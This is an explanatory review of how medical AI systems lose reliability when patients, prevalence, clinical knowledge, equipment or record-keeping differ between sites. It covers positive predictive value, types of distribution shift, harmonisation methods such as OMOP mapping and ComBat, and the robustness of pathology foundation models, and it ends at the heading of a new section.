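# Reliability of medical AI when data and clinical settings change

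## What reliability means for medical AI and how settings change

Medical AI systems are programs that learn from past medical data to help with new patients. Some estimate risk, some mark suspicious areas on images, and some answer questions in ordinary language. A system is reliable if it continues to perform well where and when people use it. Good results at the hospital that supplied the training data are weak evidence of reliability, because other hospitals have different patients, equipment and record-keeping practices, and the same hospital changes from year to year.

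Medical AI systems fall into two broad families, conventional models and large language models (LLMs). A conventional model does one medical task. Risk models, for example, use values from a patient's health record to estimate the probability of an event. QRISK does this for cardiovascular disease, and the Epic Sepsis Model, built into a widely used record system, does it for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Image models, which are also conventional models, look for disease in X-rays, scans, skin photographs or endoscopy pictures. An LLM is a general model that learns from very large amounts of text and then writes text on request. *A roadmap for medical large language models* (Sha, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists decision support, medical documentation and communication with patients among its uses in medicine. The two families differ in how well anyone can describe the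 setting they come from. The developers of a risk model can usually say which patients it learned from, but outsiders often cannot determine this for an LLM. Sha and colleagues list the training data for GPT-4 as "not reported".

A 2024 review of safety problems in medical AI by Wang, Zhang and colleagues grouped five problems under reliability. Harmonisation means converting data from different sites (hospitals, clinics or laboratories) so that the same value means the same thing everywhere. The review lists consistent performance but doesn't discuss it separately; here it means that a system gives the same answer for the same case when someone runs it twice, words the question differently or repeats the scan. Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a system gives and how often the predicted event occurs. Generalisation is the ability to work on patients from sites or periods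 not used to build the system. Adaptation means changing a system, or its input, so that it works in a particular new setting.

### Why the same test can give mostly false alarms

Most conventional models produce a score, and a hospital sets an alert threshold. A score above the threshold triggers an action, such as a message to a nurse. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who score above the threshold. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition who score below it. Lowering the threshold catches more patients who have the condition but also causes more false alarms.

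A nurse who receives an alert needs a different number, the chance that this patient really has the condition. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct, and it depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition in the first place. Bayes' theorem ties the four quantities together. In the form printed by Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, it reads:

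PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

When a condition is rarer, a smaller share of a test's alarms are correct, even if the test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. For example, a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity might be used on 1,000 patients. At 10% prevalence, it flags 80 of the 100 patients who have the condition and 90 of the 900 who do not, so 80 of 170 alarms (47%) are correct. In a clinic where prevalence is 2%, it flags 16 of the 20 patients who have the condition and 98 of the 980 who do not, so only 16 of 114 alarms (14%) are correct. An alarm multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which here is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. Odds of 1 to 9 therefore become 8 to 9 in the first setting, and odds of 1 to 49 become 8 to 49 in the second.

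AUROC, the measure that developers report most often, would not show this. It is the probability that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It measures discrimination, which is how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. Because it always compares one patient with the condition to one without, the proportion of patients in the clinic who have the condition does not affect it.

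When a disease is rarer, a much smaller share of a model's alarms can be correct, as a recent competition using real images showed. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on RARE25, in which 11 teams built models to find early neoplasia (abnormal growth that is or may become cancer) in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet for which patients have regular endoscopies. The best entry reached an AUROC of 0.920. With the threshold set at 90% sensitivity, 32% of its alarms were correct on the full test set, where 3,232 of 26,408 images (about 12%) showed neoplasia. The organisers then resampled the test images to one neoplastic image per hundred normal ones, the ratio they expect in routine surveillance. The best entry's share of correct alarms fell to 3.5%, and no team reached 4%.

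Nearly all of that fall comes from the change in the ratio of normal to abnormal images. On the full set, 32% of alarms were correct, which implies that roughly 27% of the normal images set off an alarm. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the same false-alarm rate gives a PPV of about 3.3%. These figures count images rather than patients, and all the images came from one endoscopy system, so they do not show how many false alarms an endoscopist would see in a working day. Still, a reader who knew only the AUROC could badly overestimate how useful the model would be.

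### Four ways in which a setting can change

Prevalence is one of several things that differ between sites. To keep them apart it helps to write X for what a model receives (laboratory values, an image, the text of a question) and Y for what it is supposed to get right (whether the patient has sepsis, or what the correct answer is). The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each combination of the two occurs at a site. It splits in two ways:

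P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

A distribution shift is any difference in P(X,Y), the joint distribution of patients' findings X and outcomes Y, between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. This distribution can be factored in two ways. P(X)P(Y|X) describes which patients appear and which outcomes go with their findings, while P(Y)P(X|Y) describes how common the outcome is and which findings go with it. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) defines the basic types of shift by which factor changes while the other factor in the same product stays fixed.

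If the patients change, P(X) changes, but a given set of findings still carries the same risk, so P(Y|X) stays the same. Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones. Similarly, a hospital might check an LLM's summaries on adult wards and then start using it on the children's ward. The ages, doses and diagnoses in the notes would be different, but the standard for a faithful summary would be the same. In theory, this is the mildest kind of shift. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that a well-fitted model carries over directly if its training data covered the sorts of patients it will now see. There is no such guarantee for patients outside that range.

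When only prevalence changes, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not, because the disease looks the same in those who have it. This can happen when a model trained before an outbreak is used during one. Moving a model between hospitals also changes prevalence, but rarely prevalence alone. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* compared test data from Duke, where 36 of 78 cases were malignant, with data from Emory (27 of 103) and a collection called iCAD (447 of 449). All the models performed worse on the Emory and iCAD data, but the patients at Emory were also younger and those in iCAD older, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the loss came from prevalence. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* points out that prevalence differs between places because the causes of a disease are more common in some than in others.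 Two hospitals where the causes differ may therefore see different forms of the disease as well as different numbers of cases.

LLMs are also sensitive to prevalence, but less systematically, because no one enters a figure for it. Fukushima and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) the histories and image descriptions from 322 published radiology quiz cases and asked for three possible diagnoses. They kept the findings the same and varied what the prompt said about the setting. With no information about the setting, the model listed the right diagnosis in 64.9% of cases. This rose to 70.2% when it was told that these were quiz cases, in which rare diseases are more likely, and fell to 59.9% when the prompt placed it in a primary care clinic. In one case, a rare benign growth called a glomus tumour of the breast, the model listed the tumour first when given no context, but in the primary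 care version it left the tumour out and gave more familiar diagnoses instead.

A shift towards common diseases would have been sensible in a real clinic, and was wrong here only because the clinic was fictional. The experiment shows that a sentence about the setting can shift a model's answers by several points in either direction. However, it was small, with one model and a single run per prompt, and the cases may have been in the model's training text.

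A second line of evidence concerns an LLM's default tendencies when the prompt gives no guidance. *MoBayes* (2026) sorted 49 diseases into common, medium and rare, and compared a newer model, GPT-5.4, working alone as the diagnosing doctor, with a system that leaves the probability calculations to a separate statistical program. GPT-5.4 did much worse on the rare diseases. It declined to give a diagnosis more often, and was less accurate when it gave one. The paper attributes this to common diseases taking up more of the training text, which leads the model to assign them higher probabilities. The gap is unlikely to be due only to rare diseases being harder to recognise, because the second system performed almost equally well across the three groups.

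The relation between findings and outcome can itself change, so that P(Y|X) differs even for patients with the same findings. This is usually called concept shift. A new treatment can cause it by improving the outlook for patients who would once have died. A new definition can also cause it. When the criteria for sepsis changed from Sepsis-2 to Sepsis-3, the emphasis moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ failure, and, as Butler and colleagues note, this changed which patients counted as having sepsis. According to *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted models of hospital occupancy because admissions shifted towards high-risk patients while people with milder illness stayed away. The paper classes this as a changed relation, although the mix of patients had clearly changed too.

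The same thing happens to an LLM when medical advice changes and yesterday's right answer becomes wrong. In 2024, the European Association of Urology's guideline recommended considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan for urothelial cancer, which arises in the lining of the bladder and urinary tract. The 2025 edition removed the recommendation after the drug's approval for this use was withdrawn in the United States. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this reversal to show how outdated knowledge becomes unsafe advice. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) drew 16,501 questions from systematic reviews, identified 512 on which the medical consensus had changed, and found that all eight LLMs they tested relied on outdated knowledge.

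*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tested models on guideline revisions under three conditions. In the first, the model received evidence of the revision and had to work out the new recommendation. In the second, it saw only the earlier recommendation and its year, and in the third it saw neither. Missing information could explain a failure in the second or third condition, but not in the first.

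The last kind of change is in how staff and machines measure or record the patient. The two factorisations above do not isolate it, so Castro and colleagues add a variable Z for the patient's true physical state, which nobody observes directly. The image or reading X is then an imperfect measurement of Z. In what they call acquisition shift, a new scanner or protocol changes P(X|Z) while the patients and their diseases stay the same.

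Suppose one hospital's monitors read blood pressure 10 points higher than another's. A patient whose pressure shows as 95 at the first hospital would show as 85 at the second, so a reading of 95 means a different level of risk at each. A change in measurement alone therefore alters both P(X) and P(Y|X), and in the data it can look like a change in patients. Butler and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Its developers see that the inputs are distributed differently and try importance weighting, which gives more influence to the training patients who resemble those at the new site. This does not help because the difference comes from the monitors, and the remedy is to bring their readings into line.

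Records can shift in the same way without any machine being involved. Butler and colleagues mention models trained on body mass index measured by clinic staff and then given figures reported by patients. They also say that language models trained on Western medical data fail to adapt to local dialects and culturally specific descriptions of symptoms in low- and middle-income countries, so the same illness may reach the model as different text.

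Moving a model between hospitals usually involves several of these changes at once, and Butler and colleagues consider such joint shifts more common than not in healthcare. Combined changes can cause harm that no single change would. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer model trained mostly on high-resolution research scans of younger men, then used in clinics with older patients and ordinary scanners. If the training data mixed the two settings, the model could learn that poor image quality predicts cancer. Image quality would then be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. A hospital's routines can create similar shortcuts in health records. Vallée (2026), in *Toward universal representations of the living*, describes a hypothetical early-warning model that performs well by detecting when doctors order laboratory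 tests and how closely nurses monitor a patient. The model fails at a hospital with different routines, even though human physiology is the same there.

### The order of the work

Because these shifts differ, the work has a natural order. Making the data comparable comes first, because a disagreement between two monitors will otherwise distort every later result. The developer or hospital can then test the finished model on patients from elsewhere and check whether the same case reliably gets the same answer. The predicted probabilities need a separate check, since a change in prevalence can make them inaccurate even if the model still ranks patients correctly. Adapting the model makes sense only after these checks, when there is some evidence of which kind of shift has occurred, because reweighting patients won't fix a miscalibrated monitor and correcting for prevalence won't fix an outdated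 guideline. Monitoring has to continue for as long as the system is in use, because distribution shift can also develop over time at a single site, which is called drift.

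## Making data from different hospitals comparable

Two hospitals can record the same fact about a patient in forms that a program treats as different. For example, one laboratory may report a fasting glucose of 126 mg/dL while another reports the same result as 7.0 mmol/L. Developers usually deal with units and missing values first, then with the codes for diagnoses and tests, then with scanner settings. Finally, they apply a statistical correction to any remaining differences. This step is riskier than the earlier ones because it can remove signs of disease along with the effects of the scanner.

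### Units and missing values

Converting a unit takes one multiplication if someone recorded the unit in a form a program can read, but often nobody did. In *Addressing Data Quality Challenges in Lung Cancer Data*, Declerck, Deschepper and colleagues (2026) moved lung cancer records from Ghent University Hospital into the OMOP Common Data Model, a standard set of tables and vocabularies that lets many hospitals run the same query on their own data. They then compared the standard concept they had assigned to each variable with the one a Belgian project's data dictionary prescribed. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Laboratory tests averaged 0.97, but units averaged only 0.37, which corresponds to about 16 exact matches among 43 unit variables. They attribute the low agreement on units to differences in how staff recorded them. A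 low score does not always mean bad data, since gender scored 0 because the dictionary had no entry for it.

Some information was lost in the move. Ghent's doctors recorded smoking, alcohol and drug use together in one free-text box. The team used no language-processing software and could not separate the three, so the lung cancer dataset lacked smoking status. The first attempt also lost about half the patients, partly because the hospital's systems had conflicting records of who had lung cancer. Repeated corrections recovered all but one of the missing patients.

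Values can be missing for different reasons at different hospitals, so researchers need to find out why before filling them in. Shi, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical methods to harmonize electronic health record data across healthcare systems*, compared diabetes patients aged 50 and over at Kaiser Permanente Washington and Kaiser Permanente Northwest, two regional branches of one American health organisation. HbA1c, the usual measure of long-term blood sugar, was missing for 42% of patients in Washington and 5% in the Northwest, partly because Washington's record system does not capture results of tests ordered by outside clinics. A model trained in the Northwest might learn to treat a missing HbA1c as a sign that the doctor saw no need for the test, when a Washington patient could have had it elsewhere. Replacing every missing value with an average would hide this difference without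 correcting it.

### Why shared codes are not enough

Standard vocabularies give each clinical fact a code. ICD-10 covers diagnoses, LOINC covers laboratory tests, and SNOMED CT covers a wide range of clinical concepts, arranged in a hierarchy from general to specific. A common data model such as OMOP specifies which table a fact belongs in and which vocabulary describes it, but a doctor or billing clerk may still have several acceptable codes to choose from. At Ghent, cancer in the upper lobe of the lung appeared as C34.1 or C34.10. The codes have the same clinical meaning, but they led to different OMOP concepts because the project's dictionary listed only the shorter form.

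A common data model did not eliminate coding differences between the two Kaiser branches, even though their patients were similar. Both branches had already converted their records to the model used by the US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel network for monitoring drug safety. Their patients had the same average age (62.8), the same proportion of women and similar rates of heart disease, kidney disease and depression. After adjusting for patient characteristics, Shi and colleagues still found significant differences in the use of 8,348 of 65,935 codes, or 13%. About 6% of all codes were more than five times as frequent in Washington, and 4% were more than five times as frequent in the Northwest.

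The two branches recorded cataract codes at almost the same overall rate (a ratio of 1.03), but they used different codes. Washington recorded "cataract extraction status, right eye" 3,950 times and the Northwest 199 times, while the Northwest more often used codes for unspecified conditions. A model that relied on the right-eye code would find very few operated cataracts in the Northwest. The team's clinicians traced the difference to billing. Outside providers, who often use specific codes to get paid, generated 47% of the ophthalmology codes in Washington and less than 1% in the Northwest.

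To correct this, the team borrowed a method from machine translation. They gave each code a vector, a list of numbers based on which other codes appear alongside it in patients' records. They rotated Washington's vectors to line them up with the Northwest's, then linked each Washington code to the nearest Northwest code in the same clinical category. The sites had to share only summary counts. To test the mapping, the team trained a classifier to predict a patient's branch from cataract codes alone. Its AUROC was 0.715 before the mapping and 0.586 after it, where 0.5 is chance level.

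This is progress, but a mapping could also confuse the classifier by discarding useful detail. The simplest matching rule converted Washington's separate codes for cataract extraction in the left, right and unspecified eye to the Northwest's code for the right eye. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove differences in coding habits as well as clinically meaningful ones. They did not test whether the mapping helped a prediction model trained at one branch work at another.

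Many hospitals start with local terms that belong to no standard vocabulary. In *Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that uses language models to match such terms to SNOMED CT. GPT-4o translates Korean terms into English, and the tool looks for an identical phrase in SNOMED CT or among terms that other hospitals have already mapped. If it finds none, a second model searches for the phrase closest in meaning. The researchers ran the tool on about 173,000 diagnosis and surgical procedure codes from four South Korean hospital networks and compared its suggestions with expert-reviewed mappings. The table gives the percentage of terms for which the tool's first suggestion was correct, before and after it had access to mappings from the other three networks.

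| Hospital network | Diagnoses, before | Diagnoses, after | Procedures, before | Procedures, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ewha Womans | 73.4 | 97.4 | 64.9 | 98.5 |
| DongSan | 72.7 | 97.2 | 66.6 | 97.9 |
| Kyung Hee | 67.9 | 81.4 | 59.7 | 65.1 |
| Korea University | 69.3 | 73.2 | 61.6 | 66.1 |

The near-perfect scores at Ewha Womans and DongSan come mostly from reusing mappings that people had already made. Once the tool had these shared mappings, it found identical phrases for 94% to 98% of the terms at the two networks, probably because they use the same record system. The other two networks are a better guide to what a new hospital could expect. At Korea University, the first suggestion was wrong for about 12,000 of 44,646 diagnoses. The top five suggestions included the right answer for 89.7% of all the diagnoses, which makes the work easier, but a person still has to choose from the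 list.

People still had to expand abbreviations by hand because "MS", for example, means multiple sclerosis in neurology and mitral stenosis in cardiology. They also had to write new SNOMED CT concepts where none fitted, and recognise terms with no valid match because the tool was not designed to return "none". The share of terms that needed manual mapping fell from 100% to 70%, and the average time per term fell from 10 minutes to 2.4. Those figures come from Kakao Healthcare, which built the tool and employs some of the paper's authors. Nobody checked the quality of GPT-4o's translations separately, so it is unclear how many of the errors came from translation.

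### Scanners and the ComBat correction

With images, the differences begin when the scan is taken. A CT scan depends on the machine, the voltage of its X-ray tube and the reconstruction kernel, which is the filter used to turn raw measurements into a picture. An MRI scan depends on the strength of the magnet and the thickness of each slice, among other settings. Hospitals can agree on a scanning protocol, but differences remain even between identical machines with identical settings, as Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) note in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*. One way to measure these differences is to scan the same volunteers, or an object with known properties, on every machine, so that any difference must come from the equipment. However, this costs money and has to be repeated as the equipment changes.

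Most existing datasets have no such scans, so researchers estimate the scanner's effect from the patients themselves. The usual method is ComBat, which statisticians developed for genetic data. It works on measurements taken from images, such as the thickness of a brain region, rather than on the images. Jodoin, Edde and colleagues (2025), in *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI*, set out the model. For one measurement y from patient j at site i, it reads:

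y_ij = α + x_ij β + γ_i + δ_i ε_ij

Here α is the overall mean and x_ij β is the effect of covariates, which are known characteristics such as age and sex. The site adds an offset γ_i to every reading and multiplies the random noise ε_ij by a scale δ_i. ComBat estimates the offset and scale and removes them in three steps.

It first fits α and β to the pooled data from all sites and expresses each reading as a distance from its expected value, in units of the pooled standard deviation σ:

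z_ij = (y_ij − α − x_ij β) / σ

It then finds the mean and spread of these z values at each site, which give the standardised offset γ*_i and scale δ*_i. A small site gives unreliable estimates, so ComBat pulls each one towards the average for all the measurements taken at that site. Finally, it subtracts the offset, divides by the scale and converts the result back to the original units:

harmonised y_ij = σ (z_ij − γ*_i) / δ*_i + α + x_ij β

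Suppose a brain region is expected to be 2.5 mm thick in a person of a given age and sex, the pooled standard deviation is 0.2 mm, and a scanner measures 3.0 mm. The measurement is 2.5 standard deviations above the expected value. If that scanner's offset is 1.5 standard deviations and its scale is 1.25, the corrected deviation is (2.5 − 1.5) / 1.25 = 0.8 standard deviations, and the harmonised thickness is 2.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 2.66 mm. The region is still thicker than expected, but most of the excess came from the scanner.

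ComBat assumes that age and the other covariates have the same effect at every site. Jodoin and colleagues show that an ordinary scanner fault can break this assumption. If a scanner inflates every reading by 10%, it also inflates the yearly change with age by 10%, and ComBat has no term to correct that. Adding a hospital also changes the pooled averages, and therefore the corrected values for every hospital already in the dataset. Jodoin and colleagues recommend matching each site separately to one fixed reference dataset, which keeps existing values unchanged when a hospital is added but does not correct the inflated age effect.

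### When the correction removes the disease

ComBat treats any average difference between sites as a site effect unless the covariates explain it. If one hospital supplies most of the patients and another most of the healthy volunteers, much of the effect of the disease looks like a difference between hospitals, and ComBat removes it. Researchers often avoid this by including the outcome among the covariates, so that ComBat preserves differences related to the outcome. But harmonising a new patient's scan then requires that patient's outcome, which is what the model is supposed to predict. Using test patients' outcomes in this way is data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model or its preprocessing and inflates the measured performance.

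Nieto and colleagues measured both problems by predicting people's ages from brain scans. In one experiment, they used four datasets, each from a single site, and kept a different age range from each: 19 to 26, 27 to 40, 41 to 60 and 61 to 79. This made site and age almost the same information. (The paper gives the sample as 200 scans per dataset in one place and 118 in another.) In a second experiment, they used three datasets that covered the same wide range of ages. The table shows the mean error in years.

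| Treatment of the data | Each site has its own age range | All sites have the same age range |
|---|---|---|
| No harmonisation | 6.20 | 6.31 |
| ComBat without age as a covariate | 15.93 | 6.04 |
| ComBat with age, on all data before the test split | 3.82 | 6.03 |
| ComBat with age, fitted on training data only | 4.28 | 6.15 |
| PrettYharmonize | 4.12 | 6.31 |

When site and age were correlated, ComBat without age as a covariate removed so much of the age signal that the model predicted roughly the average age for everyone. Including age reduced the error to about 4 years, but only because the true ages leaked into the corrected data. Fitting ComBat on the training data alone did not prevent this leakage, because correcting a test scan still required the person's true age.

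PrettYharmonize, proposed by Nieto and colleagues, avoids using the true answer. It harmonises each test scan several times, assuming a different answer each time, and makes a prediction from every version. A second model, trained on how predictions differ when the assumed answer is right or wrong, combines them into one. The apparent large improvement, to an error of 4.12 years, does not show that PrettYharmonize predicts age from the brain any better than a model without harmonisation, because in this experiment a person's approximate age can be inferred from the site alone. The ages within the four datasets had standard deviations of 1.6, 4.0, 6.1 and 5.0 years, so guessing each dataset's average age, without looking at any scans, would give an average error of at most about 4.2 years.

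A test on simulated data gives clearer evidence that PrettYharmonize can remove a site effect. Each dataset had about 1,000 people from eight sites, with 18 brain measurements each. In four of the datasets, the measurements were related to the outcome only through differences between sites. An uncorrected classifier used those differences to score 75% to 83% in balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy in each class, where chance is 50%. PrettYharmonize reduced the score to between 52% and 59%. On four other datasets with a real signal and no site effect, it lowered the score by at most 1.5 points.

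The same pattern appeared when Nieto and colleagues predicted which patients with sepsis would die in hospital. They removed nearly all the survivors from ten hospitals and nearly all the deaths from ten others. On these data, PrettYharmonize reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for unharmonised data and 0.57 for ComBat without the outcome. Recognising the hospital probably contributed a good deal to the high scores, because most patients at each hospital had the same outcome. When each hospital contributed equal numbers of survivors and deaths, identifying the hospital no longer helped predict the outcome. All five approaches then scored between 0.69 and 0.72, and harmonisation did no better than pooling the data.

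Researchers also have to decide what counts as a "site" for ComBat. Lozano-Montoya, Urbanos and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Batch-Variable Selection for ComBat-Based Radiomic Harmonization*, studied measurements of the shape, brightness and texture of tumours on scans. Their lung CT collection came from a single hospital with several scanners, so correcting by hospital would have changed nothing. They built a program that picks the scanner settings with the largest effects and makes no correction when the effects are too small to matter. In simulations, it found the right setting in 92.9% of trials and made no correction in 99.2% of trials where none was needed. In the lung scans, it chose the reconstruction kernel. Correcting for that setting alone cut the rate at which a statistical test detected a scanner effect from 0.276 to 0.032, almost as low as the rate after correcting for six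 settings.

The cleaner data did not produce better predictions. Lozano-Montoya and colleagues predicted lung cancer stage, two-year survival, and whether breast tumours would disappear after drug treatment, and they tested the breast tumour predictions on three outside groups of patients. Their correction strategy did not differ significantly in AUROC from the other strategies or from leaving the data uncorrected. Together, this result and Nieto's balanced experiments are a good reason to compare any ComBat pipeline with pooling the uncorrected data before adopting it.

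### Stains and scanners in pathology

Pathologists examine thin slices of tissue that a laboratory has coloured with dyes. The colours vary with the laboratory's chemicals and procedures, and the scanner that digitises the slide adds further differences. Much recent work in this field uses foundation models, which learn from very large collections of slides and serve as the base for many specific tasks. These models turn each small patch of an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Ideally, patches of the same cancer would have similar embeddings wherever they came from.

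De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, devised the Robustness Index to check this. For every patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings, its nearest neighbours, and counted how many showed the same type of cancer and how many came from the same medical centre. The index is the ratio of the two totals:

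Robustness Index = same-class neighbours / same-centre neighbours

They used 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five centres, with 10 slides for each available combination and 10 patches from each slide. Of the ten models they tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h each scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. Even a model whose embeddings captured neither cancer type nor centre would score about 1, because the groups of patches by cancer type happened to be the same sizes as the groups by centre.

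The centre also influenced the mistakes. When a simple nearest-neighbour classifier predicted the wrong cancer type, de Jong and colleagues checked which patches had caused the error. If the centre made no difference, a fifth of these patches should have come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. Another simple classifier identified the centre from Phikon-v2's embeddings with 99.3% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 83%.

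A later benchmark, PathoROB, covers 28 biological classes from 34 centres in three datasets. It also reports a "robustness index", but on a different scale. De Jong's index counts neighbours that share both the class and the centre, and they appear above and below the line. PathoROB leaves them out, along with neighbours that share neither. It counts only SO, the neighbours of the same class from another centre, and OS, the neighbours of another class from the same centre:

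PathoROB index = SO / (SO + OS)

The PathoROB index runs from 0 to 1, and no formula converts it to de Jong's index or back, because de Jong's also depends on the number of neighbours that share both class and centre. If SO is 15 and OS is 10, the PathoROB index is always 0.6, but de Jong's is 1.5 with no such neighbours and 1.17 with 20. The two scales correspond only when SO equals OS, which gives 1 on de Jong's index and 0.5 on PathoROB's. Virchow2's scores of 1.2 in the first study and roughly 0.86 on PathoROB therefore do not show that it became less robust.

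In the original PathoROB study, Kömen and colleagues scored 20 models for robustness, with results from 0.463 to 0.877, as summarised in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025). Models trained on more data tended to be more robust. Kömen and colleagues also tried stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of every slide to match a reference, together with a statistical correction of the embeddings, but models still performed worse across centres. Stain normalisation cannot correct differences in a scanner's optics, resolution or image compression, and it may remove colour that helps with a diagnosis.

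### Training models to ignore the stain and scanner

In 2026, two groups fine-tuned the foundation models themselves, which means they continued the models' training on a smaller, more specific set of data. They aimed to make the models less sensitive to differences in equipment at any hospital, whereas fine-tuning on one hospital's patients tries to fit a model to that hospital. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes an open method called SPECTRA. Its training slides come from a public collection in which 46 types of human tissue went through 13 staining procedures and seven scanners, so the same spot of tissue appears in 91 versions.

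At each training step, the model receives a patch with one combination of stain and scanner and many candidate patches with another. The model is trained to give the matching candidate the embedding most similar to that of the first patch. Because all the candidates share the same stain and scanner, those features do not help identify the match, and the model has to rely on the tissue.

SPECTRA raised the PathoROB index of all seven models tested. Phikon-v2 rose from 0.470 to 0.836 and Virchow2 from 0.861 to 0.909. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the developers used PathoROB scores to choose which version of each fine-tuned model to keep. They also tested the models on stains and scanners left out of training. The models found the matching patch among 256 from another scanner at least 99% of the time, up from 75–98%. However, the patches came from the same tissue locations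 as the training patches, so the test did not cover new patients.

In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) report a similar improvement for ten models, from an average of 0.72 to 0.87. Their most striking example is Phikon-v2 on lymph node slides from five Dutch hospitals, where the index rose from 0.019 to 0.702. Before fine-tuning, when the embeddings were grouped automatically, the groups partly matched the hospitals and were unrelated to whether a patch contained cancer. Afterwards, the groups largely matched whether a patch contained cancer and no longer matched the hospitals. None of the five hospitals had supplied data for the fine-tuning. The authors work for or with the company Waiv and have released two of the fine-tuned models. According to the SPECTRA paper, as of September 2026 they had not described the training method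 in enough detail for others to repeat it.

It is less clear how much a better index helps with diagnosis. In the SPECTRA tests, accuracy on PathoROB's own classification tasks changed by no more than half a percentage point on average, even where the index nearly doubled. Average performance improved on two other sets of tasks, predicting gene activity and classifying whole slides, but several models' probabilities became less well calibrated.

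Comparisons of existing models also give mixed results. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amorr and Naranjo, 2025) tested eight models on 621 slides from two Spanish hospitals with different scanners. Models whose embeddings separated the hospitals less tended to identify the type of skin tumour more accurately, although eight models are too few to establish this firmly. Ebbert and Della Corte found an exception in prostate cancer grading. The embeddings of HistoEncoder, a model trained on prostate tissue, revealed the source slide more clearly than those of the other six models, yet HistoEncoder was the best at grading slides it had not seen. Their test used only nine slides, all from one hospital, but a model can retain information about an image's source without relying on it for the diagnosis.

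### Clinical notes as input to language models

Differences in how hospitals write notes affect an LLM much as differences between scanners affect an imaging model. A note template may fill in normal findings that nobody checked. Doctors copy text from one day's note to the next, so an old symptom can look current. "Creatinine 1.2" with no unit is clear where the laboratory uses mg/dL, but a hospital that uses µmol/L would write the same result as 106. Abbreviations change meaning between departments, and in some countries staff mix two languages in one record. ComBat can't correct these differences by estimating an offset and scale, because they lie in words and their context.

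Park's mapping experiment gives some indirect evidence of the effect. It applied the same preparation rules, translation model and search to terms from all four networks. Without the shared mappings, the first suggestion was correct for 68% to 73% of diagnoses and 60% to 67% of procedures, a modest gap between networks. Unclear abbreviations were one of the three main sources of error. However, the experiment used short terms. A full note gives a model more context for working out an abbreviation, but also more copied and outdated text to misread, so the results cannot show how much a new template would change an LLM's summary or diagnosis.

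Hospitals can do some of the harmonising before the text reaches the model by attaching units to every result, expanding abbreviations according to the department, and marking which passages came from earlier notes. Park's system lets each hospital set its own rules for this preparation, but the researchers turned that feature off for the test, so its benefit remains unmeasured. An LLM might also recover information that older methods lose, such as the smoking histories in Ghent's free-text box. Someone would have to check its extractions against a sample of the original notes, because the model's mistakes would look like any other value in the harmonised data.

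### Removing differences or training on varied data

Developers can try to remove the differences between hospitals, or they can train on data from many hospitals so that the model learns to ignore them. Removing the differences is clearly the better choice for units and codes. For example, converting a glucose result from 126 mg/dL to 7.0 mmol/L loses no information, and it spares the model from having to learn that the two values are equivalent. Mapping codes needs more caution because it can merge conditions that doctors had reason to separate.

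The evidence favours first pooling images from different hospitals without statistical correction. Correction with ComBat gave no clear gain in Nieto's balanced experiments or in the predictions by Lozano-Montoya and colleagues, and it did serious harm when site and outcome were correlated. Both studies covered a limited set of tasks, and ComBat might help more in a dataset with stronger scanner effects. Developers can check this by testing models built with and without the correction on a hospital that contributed no training data, without using that hospital's outcomes in the correction.

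Varied training data does not fully solve the problem either. The Cancer Genome Atlas, one of the largest public collections of pathology slides, includes tissue from more than 140 institutions. But according to the SPECTRA paper, each of its source codes stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so a model can learn to recognise the source instead of the disease. Some chest X-ray models have learned similar shortcuts from the hospital where an image was taken. The number of hospitals matters less than whether each contributes patients with and without the condition. SPECTRA's training slides meet a stricter version of that requirement, because every type of tissue appears under every stain and scanner. Few hospitals can produce data like that, but developers can at least count cases and controls at each site before training and recruit more patients where one group is nearly absent.

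## Testing prediction and imaging models at new hospitals

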